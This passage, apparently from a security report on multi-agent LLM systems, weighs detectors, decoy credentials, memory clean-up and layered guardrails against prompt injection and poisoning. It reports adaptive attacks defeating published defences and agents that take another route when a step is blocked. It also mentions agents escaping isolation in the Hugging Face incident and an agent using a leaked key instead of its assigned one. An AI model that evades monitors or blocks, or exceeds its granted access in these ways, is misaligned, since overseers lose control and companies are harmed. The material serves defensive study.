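| Method | What it could catch | Where it would fail |
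|---|---|---|
| Signatures of known attacks | A tool server whose hash matches a known malicious release | A new malicious server or a reworded email |
| Departures from normal behaviour | A planning agent that changes fifty supplier records in an hour | One false change among several genuine ones |
| Departures from a written specification | A payment with no earlier look-up of a purchase order | The invoice fraud, if the agent carries out every required step |

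Signature-based detectors do badly against tool servers with hidden malicious code. In *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026), one such detector, Suricata, missed these servers because its signatures describe known software exploits. Another conventional detector flagged every sample but still scored 0.974 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, which is possible only if about 95% of the samples were malicious.

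A specification can cover more than the order of tool calls. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites VIGIL, a system that also checks the calls' arguments and how values flow between calls. But as with IoT devices, somebody has to keep the specification up to date.

Looking for abnormal behaviour avoids that work, but the planning agent's tasks vary. A detector trained on ordinary invoice runs would probably raise an alarm when the finance director asked for a summary of the year's spending. The company could keep updating the detector's baseline of normal behaviour, but the detector could then come to treat a slow attack as normal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated an agent whose choice of tools gradually drifted. The anomaly score rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 over the next 38 steps as the detector adapted to the drift.

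### Experiments with tool calls and message graphs

All of these methods need a record of what the agents did. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to log tool calls, so the company has to set up its own logging.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested what such a log should contain. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. Zavrak measured performance by the probability that a detector gives an attacked session a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used only tool names, response lengths and similar details reached about 0.64. The best detector given the text of the calls and responses reached 0.975.

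Those figures come from tasks that were not in the training data. When the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the score without the text rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because the detector had partly learned to recognise the tasks. Published scores from detectors trained and tested on the same tasks may therefore be much too high.

Other detectors look at how agents interact. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a team as a graph and looks for anomalies in single agents, the links between them and whole paths. It relies on a language model to judge what it finds, so hostile text might mislead the detector as well as the agents. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a smaller model on graphs of 4,494 normal runs, which record the steps, the tools, the delegation between agents and the flow of data. It flags any run that is too far from all 150 patterns of normal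 work it has learned.

| Test | Attacks or failures detected | Normal runs flagged | When the result is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, main dataset | 92.7% | 7.1% | After the session |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | After the session |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, ATBench | 82.7% | 0.89% | After each step, typically within 0.1 seconds |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues, three datasets combined | 89.4% | 0.89% | After each step, typically within 0.1 seconds |

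Both studies took their unsafe runs from ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. Zavrak compared them with ATBench's safe runs, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues took their normal runs from a different collection of household tasks, science exercises and online shopping. Their detector may have succeeded partly by recognising which collection a run came from, so Zavrak's weaker results are probably a better guide to what a company would see.

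Both detectors are also weak against the attacks that matter most to the invoice company. Skynet detected fewer of the attacks that reach an agent through material it reads, because the resulting runs look much like normal ones. An attacker who puts a false account number in a payment call changes only a tool's input, and one of Zavrak's neural networks caught only 37% of the 57 test sessions with that kind of change.

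Even a false-alarm rate of 0.89% can be a burden. Suppose the company processes 1,000 invoices a day, each in its own run, and one run is compromised. Skynet's combined rates would give

999 × 0.0089 ≈ 8.9 false alarms and 1 × 0.894 ≈ 0.9 real ones,

so about 9% of alarms would be real. At the 7.1% rate in Zavrak's main test, there would be 71 false alarms a day and only about 1% of alarms would be real.

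Detection speed matters as well as accuracy. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) compared fixed alarm thresholds with thresholds that adapt to recent behaviour. Adaptive thresholds cut the average detection delay from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds for goal drift and from 11.7 to 4.2 seconds for safety violations. False alarms fell from 4.5% to under 1%. The paper also gives the time saved as 2.3 to 3.9 seconds, which doesn't match those averages.

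*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts the steps left in a run when the alarm goes off, because an operator can't tell from the detection time in seconds alone whether there is still anything to stop. It also notes whether a poisoned tool has already written to an agent's memory, in which case stopping the run is not enough.

### Decoy credentials and tools

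A decoy for agents can be a password, a tool or a service that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that adds fake tools to an agent's list and raises an alarm if the agent calls one or if incoming text mentions one by name.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on attacking agents. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. At first, the decoys sat elsewhere on the service. The agent ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and, in some sessions, put a decoy key in its place:

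| Set-up | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, no decoy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft, while the decoy only added detection. Detection is still useful because an undetected attacker can go on to try something else. The attacking model was small, and its instructions told it where to look, so a more capable agent might behave differently.

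Decoys can trigger a fast response. In a separate test, an attacker logged in to a fake service and lost access to the real one within 303 milliseconds, even though it held a valid token. Another client completed all 100 of its requests. When several agents attacked together, three lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving a decoy key. The delay depended on how long they took to use the key, because the system reacted as soon as they did.

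Legitimate agents can fall for a decoy too. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and was cut off. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong evidence but not proof, and choosing a reversible response, such as the 15-minute block in the experiment.

Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time without them.

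The invoice company could add a fictitious supplier to its database and raise an alarm if anyone tried to change the supplier's record or pay it. This might expose an intruder who alters many records, but it would not catch the original fraud, which involves a real supplier.

### A ten-hour intrusion

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives some idea of how fast a defender has to be. The team investigated a ransomware attack in which a person used AI agents to break into a company's network. Because the agents belonged to the attacker, the case is evidence about the speed of attacks, not about how a company's own agents become compromised.

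The attacker got in through a public interface, and agents mapped the company's internal services. They searched for passwords and tokens programmers had left in the company's code, then used these to enter the system that stored its other secrets. The attacker used administrator credentials from that system to take over a build pipeline, steal cloud keys, and run AI models at the company's expense. A rule protecting the company's configuration code stopped an attempt to plant backdoors in it.

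The intrusion used more than 50 catalogued techniques in under ten hours, work that Unit 42 estimates would have taken people about two weeks. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against such attacks, but the attack it describes didn't depend on any exotic method, and it says the attacker needed no previously unknown software flaw. In November 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described further campaigns in which attackers with autonomous agents also used standard tools.

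Detection prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is done.

A detector that takes a few seconds is easily fast enough for a ten-hour intrusion, but a team that reviews its logs once a day is too slow. A quick alarm is also of little use if nobody acts on it, as happened with OpenAI's first alert before the Hugging Face break-in.

The invoice fraud leaves much less time, since the planning agent could change the supplier's record and order the payment within seconds. A detector like Zavrak's, which works after a session ends, would report the fraud after the money had gone. If the company sent payments once a day instead of immediately, the detector and the staff would have hours to find a suspicious change, and few suppliers would mind the delay.

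Unit 42 advises watching for signs of attacking agents, such as bursts of requests, rapid switches between refused and accepted logins, and structured text files that pass information between agents. These signs are less distinctive in a company whose own agents work similarly.

### Removing a component

Suppose the company discovers that its database tool server is hostile. It could remove the server in this order:

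1. **Stop it.** Save its logs and a copy of its memory for the investigation, and make sure that nothing restarts it automatically.
2. **Revoke its credentials and every credential it could read.** The server holds the database password and receives the planning agent's token with each call, so the company has to replace both.
3. **Cut its connections.** Include indirect ones through shared services such as caches.
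4. **Find what it wrote.** Check the supplier database, the results it sent to the planning agent, and any notes or payments that relied on them.
5. **Rebuild it from a known state.** Use a version that predates the compromise or a different product, with new credentials.
6. **Readmit it.** Repeat the checks for a new tool server.

The first three steps should happen as close together as possible. In the ten-hour intrusion, the attacker left several ways back in, including login keys, cloud accounts, build pipelines and settings that restart a stopped program. If the defenders had closed these one at a time, the attacker could have used those still open to restore the rest. Unit 42 therefore recommends automated procedures that simultaneously revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze build pipelines and isolate accounts.

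The company should also test that the old credentials no longer work. Cline's developers believed they had revoked the token that an intruder later used to publish an altered release.

### Cleaning the shared memory

Finding what a component wrote is usually the hardest step. An engineer can reflash a compromised camera, overwriting its software with a clean copy from the manufacturer. The shared memory has no such copy, because it consists of what the agents have recorded since they started work. Emptying it would remove the hostile text, but also everything the agents had noted about suppliers. Restoring a backup works only if the company knows when the text arrived, and it loses every genuine note written since.

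Hostile text may not look hostile. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants records of supposedly successful past tasks in an agent's memory, and the agent later imitates them. The records contain no explicit harmful instruction, and they influence the agent until somebody cleans or rebuilds the memory.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can clean their own memories. The study ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one case, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores them without the date and may use them for an invoice in July.

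On average, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3%. The researchers then asked the agents to repair their memories, but didn't tell them what was wrong. The agents removed the malicious content from 86.3% of the poisoned memories, but did so without losing genuine information in only 56.1%. This second rate ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes involved the same memory system, A-MEM, with different models and agent software. A company therefore can't rely on a memory system's reputation to ensure that clean-up will work.

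An operator can do better with a record of where each note came from. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 hostile entries that scored each clean-up method as

score = H(E, U) × R,

where E is the share of hostile entries removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, R measures whether the hostile content stays away, and H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. Doing nothing makes E zero and wiping the memory makes U zero, so both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. Scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the scanners looked for typical attack phrases and the hostile entries were plausible false facts.

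The record of origin has to survive when agents rewrite their notes, for instance when the planning agent combines several into a summary of a supplier. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six current models and found that withdrawing a malicious source worked only if the origin label had carried over into the agent's notes. Labelling can also interfere with legitimate requests. With the rules enforced and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without the defence. When notes were labelled but no rules were enforced, combining trusted and untrusted notes made the whole entry untrusted, so agents asked users for details those users had already given.

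Marking a note as invalid is not a safe substitute for deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a cancelled policy and its replacement. No system enforced the cancellation in every case. Two systems returned both policies and always ranked the cancelled one first, though one of these systems returned both only after a change to its default settings. Agents that used these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

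Deleted text can also survive in summaries, search indexes and copies held elsewhere, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns. The company would have to check the supplier database as well, because a false account number there would remain even after every note about it was deleted.

### What else stops

Isolating a component also disrupts whatever depends on it. If the company stops the database server, the planning agent can't check invoices, so payments have to stop. Salayma calls this a cascading failure. An escalating failure makes a separate problem worse. For instance, staff who are already busy with the investigation might also have to handle the backlog of invoices. A common-cause failure is also possible. If both agents use the same account with a model provider, revoking that account's key stops them both.

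The earlier graph of how a compromise could spread is a useful start for mapping these dependencies, but it omits services such as the model provider. The map should also record a fallback for each component, such as an employee who can check purchase orders by hand. Salayma cites a framework that used such a map to identify critical components automatically at a real company. Another study in the survey found that some devices behaved differently after losing and regaining their connections, so a component may need monitoring after it is reconnected.

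Whether to isolate a component depends partly on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose that stopping all payments for a day costs €2,000, and that the planning agent could make one fraudulent payment of €10,000 in that time. If only 9% of alarms are real, stopping payments avoids an expected loss of

0.09 × €10,000 = €900,

which is less than it costs. Holding only the suspicious payment would be more sensible. If the alarm came from a decoy credential and had a 90% chance of being real, the expected loss would be €9,000, and the company should stop the agent. The calculation would change if the agent could make several payments before anyone intervened. With three, even the weaker alarm would justify a halt.

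### Planned retirement

Companies remove most components because they no longer need them. There is no urgency, so it is easy to switch off an agent without revoking its access. An attacker could then use that access, much as the attacker in the ten-hour intrusion advanced by collecting tokens that people had left in code.

To retire the mail-reading agent, the company should cancel the agent's mailbox password and tokens, and search code, configuration files and shared memory for copies of them. It should also remove the agent from the planning agent's list of contacts, delete its scheduled jobs, and close the network connections that only it used. Someone should take ownership of the agent's notes and decide which ones the planning agent still needs. Retiring an agent is easier when credentials expire after each task, because there are fewer that the company could forget to cancel.

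The company can also keep logging attempts to use the cancelled credentials. An attempt could come from an intruder who has found an old token, in which case the token serves as a decoy that the company didn't have to plant. It could also come from a forgotten job that still depends on the retired agent.

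## Do several imperfect layers add up to a strong defence?

The invoice company can vet new components, narrow their permissions, filter their messages and watch for unusual behaviour, but each defence misses some attacks. The usual argument for combining them is the Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies to AI safety. Each defence is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only if the holes in every slice line up. The combined protection therefore depends on whether the defences miss the same attacks.

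### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one shared cause accounts for 20% of each layer's misses. For example, all three might overlook hostile invoices in a language that none of them handles well. Those attacks make up 2% of the total and pass every layer. Each layer misses a further 8% for reasons of its own, so the share that gets through is about

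0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%.

That is some twenty times as many attacks, even though each layer would look exactly as good as before if the company tested it alone. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a similar formula for two barriers. The probability that both fail is roughly

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂,

where q_cc is the probability of a common-cause failure, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each barrier fails for its own reasons. When q_cc is much larger than the product of the other two, it practically determines the result. In the three-layer example, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness reduces the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Halving the shared cause, with each layer still missing 10%, reduces it to 1.07%.

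The difference grows when the attacker can keep trying. If the layers are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With the shared cause, it is 1 − 0.9795¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Several of these assumptions are artificial. The 20% is invented, and a real weakness might affect two layers but not the third. Attempts are also rarely independent. A hundred copies of one email would mostly succeed or fail together, which makes 87% too high. An attacker who learned from each failure, however, might do better than that. The calculation also assumes every layer gets a chance to stop every attack.

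### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately from one specification. Across a million tests, the individual versions were very reliable, but more than one version failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict.

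The programmers did not need to copy each other for this to happen. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together. Suppose that nine attacks in ten are easy and each layer misses 5% of them, while the tenth is hard and each layer misses it 55% of the time. Each layer still misses 10% overall. But three layers together miss

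0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%,

which is nearly as bad as the example with a shared cause, although the layers have no specific flaw in common.

### Language models with the same blind spots

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is approximately

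k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. The task had nothing to do with security, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who sometimes disagreed, so some of the errors are debatable.

A shared origin can make the overlap much greater. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying from different companies doesn't reliably prevent this. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors.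 Combining models can't help on questions that all of them get wrong, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this limit across 67 models.

The company might build a guard model, which checks text for attacks, on the same base as its planning agent. The agent could easily take a polite remark about new bank details for routine business, and the guard could make the same mistake for the same reason. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together:

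p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the agent follows 10% of hostile notes and the guard misses 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Hostile notes that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (average for models from different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | 4.2% |
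| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% |

The two averages come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests, in which classifiers read the internal activity of 15 models to judge true-or-false claims. They are therefore only a rough guide to detecting hostile notes. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate guard may therefore help more than choosing one from another family.

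A guard built on the same base model as the agent can still help, because its task is different and doesn't include processing the invoice. But the notes it misses are more likely to be ones the agent will follow. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly warns that robots' guardrails may fail along with the models they monitor.

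### Rules alongside a model

Yang tested whether a different kind of checker would have different blind spots. The tests included 560 harmful actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a live database. One checker was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged the same text.

| Pair of checkers | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
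|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models, each missing 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| The rules, missing 13.4%, and one of those models | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Two models from different companies overlapped about as much as two from the same company. The rules and the model together came close to the result expected from independent layers, although Yang could not rule out a correlation that the tests failed to detect. On another team's collection of commands, pairs of rules and a model were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

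A layer can be independent of the others and still be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of cloud-computing cases they were not designed for. Yang tried adding a package of rules for such cases, which reduced the rules' own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. A company that judged the package by its own accuracy would have thought it a clear improvement.

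### When the attacker adapts

Nobody in Yang's tests was trying to get around the checkers. An adaptive attacker designs an attack with knowledge of the defence, and this can change a layer's miss rate completely. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave such attackers ample computing power and set them against 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These four show the change:

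| Defence | How it works | Success of earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a test task | Near zero | Every case tested |

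Detectors that look for hostile text did little better. Adaptive attacks beat PIGuard 71% of the time and three other detectors more than 90% of the time. Against MELON, a defence that runs a task twice and compares the tool calls, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% when the attacker did. More than 500 people took part in a contest, and they also found successful attacks in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues evaluated.

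Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Even if they failed independently, three detectors that each miss 90% of attacks would together miss 73% (0.9³). Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attackers, whom a company will probably face more often than sophisticated ones.

These results are close to the worst case, because the attackers had more resources and feedback than most criminals would. Some could see the detector's confidence score. The 12 defences try to make a model resist hostile text or to detect the text's influence, and none limits the agent's permissions. Progent, which does limit them, held up much better against an attacker who kept rewriting the text, although some attacks still succeeded.

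### Attacking the whole stack

Most of these experiments attacked one defence at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, took up the case for adaptive testing and applied it to an assembled stack of seven safeguards. The attacks were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. They first attacked each safeguard separately and counted the requests that got past all of them. Then they attacked the whole stack:

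| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |

With no safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. The guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks, and the other six safeguards added too little for the test to detect. Without the guard model, those six together did better than the best of them alone, but the gain was smaller than the separate tests had suggested. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. The guard model's result also depended on the attacker, since a different kind of attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the time.

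The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 that is easy to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is more informative, and it also appeared on a second, more resistant model, where 6.3% of attacks got past all six safeguards instead of the predicted 1.3%.

Another method is to follow each attack through the layers and record where it stops. Han (2026) did this in October in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, using three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each run with five models from Chinese companies. In each attack, another agent tried to get the target to install a program that would steal decoy files.

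| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began, then stopped of its own accord | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The agent programs may look weak because they blocked only 9.1% of attacks. But they had a chance to block only the 325 attacks that the model had not stopped, and they caught a quarter of those. The overall success rate is

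(325 / 900) × (243 / 325) ≈ 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27.

Multiplying the two rates is valid even if the layers' failures are related, because the second rate covers only attacks that had already passed the first layer.

The share of attacks that succeeded was 12% against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. When a program blocked an action, the model often tried another route to the same result, so a block worked only if it covered every route. Han traced much of Hermes's advantage to a label warning the model that a message came from an untrusted sender. In one combination of model and attack, replacing the warning with neutral wording raised the attack success rate from zero to 60%. Adding a similar warning to text from tools reduced the attack success rate from 95% to zero.

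Han ran each version of the label tests only 20 times, on a combination chosen to make the effect easy to see. The attacks were not designed to defeat the labels, and Spotlighting, which also marks text by its source, failed against attackers who adapted to it. Han also chose attacks that would produce a range of outcomes, so the 27% is not a forecast for ordinary use.

### Attacks that no layer covers

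A layer misses every attack that doesn't pass through it. If someone takes over the invoice system's payment server, the attack bypasses the mail filter and the message gateway. If a third layer misses 10% of such attacks, the three together miss 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 10%, however well the first two stop the attacks that do reach them.

Chu looked for such gaps in a survey of 116 papers up to April 2026. The survey divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to governance. It also divides attacks into four groups by when they take effect: immediately, later in the same session, in a later session, or after lying dormant or building up gradually. Seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timing had no published defence.

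Researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. One is a supply-chain attack, through tools and packages, that takes effect in a later session. The other two are dormant or gradual attacks on an agent's use of tools and on coordination between agents. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tested anything that lasted beyond one session, so there was little evidence for defences that claimed to cover longer attacks. MemSecBench, which tests agents' memories, now fills part of that gap.

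The count of seven is approximate. Chu alone sorted the papers, and the search left out most advisories and reports from industry, which may describe defences for some of the empty combinations. But the survey counts a combination as covered even if a paper only claims that its defence covers it, so the true count may be higher. The four combinations with no defence and no documented attack may matter less to a company than a common attack with only one weak defence.

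### The price of another layer

Extra layers also stop legitimate work, and here independence is a disadvantage. If three layers each stop 2% of genuine invoices, and each stops different ones at random, the total is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

At 1,000 invoices a day, staff would have to check about 59, compared with 20 if all three layers stopped the same ones. The actual number may be higher. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them refused alone. The expected total, based on testing each safeguard separately, was 60, and the unprotected model refused eight.

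When layers run one after another, their delays also add up. A large guard model is slower than a fixed rule, and *Modular Safety Guardrails* suggests using a cautious fast check until the slower one finishes. Delay matters more for a moving robot than for a supplier's payment, which can usually wait a few seconds.

Guard models also need maintenance, which is easier to overlook. When Yang requested one version of a Claude model, the provider supplied another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log of each call. A change of version can greatly affect how many harmful actions a guard misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, although the older model also raised many more false alarms and the test conditions differed slightly. A company with several guard models would need to record their versions and repeat its tests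 whenever one changed.

Each layer is also something new to attack. A guard model has to read the attacker's text, which can be written to mislead the guard as well as the agent. A gateway that holds credentials for every tool is a more valuable target than any one tool. In the Hugging Face incident, agents escaped through the package service that was supposed to remove their need for a direct connection to the internet.

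### A few different layers or many similar ones

Two independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 1%. No number of layers that share a 2% weakness can match that. Yang's results point the same way, but they depend on what happens when a checker refers an action to a person instead of deciding:

| Checkers | Missed, if nobody reviews referrals | Missed, if a person stops every referred action |
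|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 19 of 560 | 5 of 560 |
| The rules and one model | 7 to 14 of 560 | 2 to 10 of 560 |
| The rules and all four models | 2 of 560 | 2 of 560 |

Without a reviewer, the rules combined with any single model missed fewer harmful actions than four models combined. With a perfect reviewer, the four models did about as well as a typical pairing of the rules with one model, but required running three more models. With a tired reviewer, the company's results would fall somewhere between these two cases.

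The most useful difference between layers is in what they rely on. In the invoice fraud, a mail filter, a guard model and the planning agent all have to interpret the same remark about new bank details, so one well-written email might get past all three. A rule that prevents the planning agent from changing supplier records doesn't depend on the email's wording. OpenAI gave its two layers of network isolation separate controls for a similar reason.

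Different layers can fail together if they rely on the same information. If the payment server checks the account number against the supplier record, and an employee approves the payment by comparing it with the same record, a false record defeats both checks. Phoning the supplier is a separate check only if the phone number comes from somewhere the attacker could not have changed, such as the original paper contract.

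For the invoice company, one inexpensive mail filter is probably enough for crude attacks. Adding more filters would help less than removing the planning agent's permission to edit bank details and checking payments against the bank's own statements. Neither of these measures depends on how a model reads an email.
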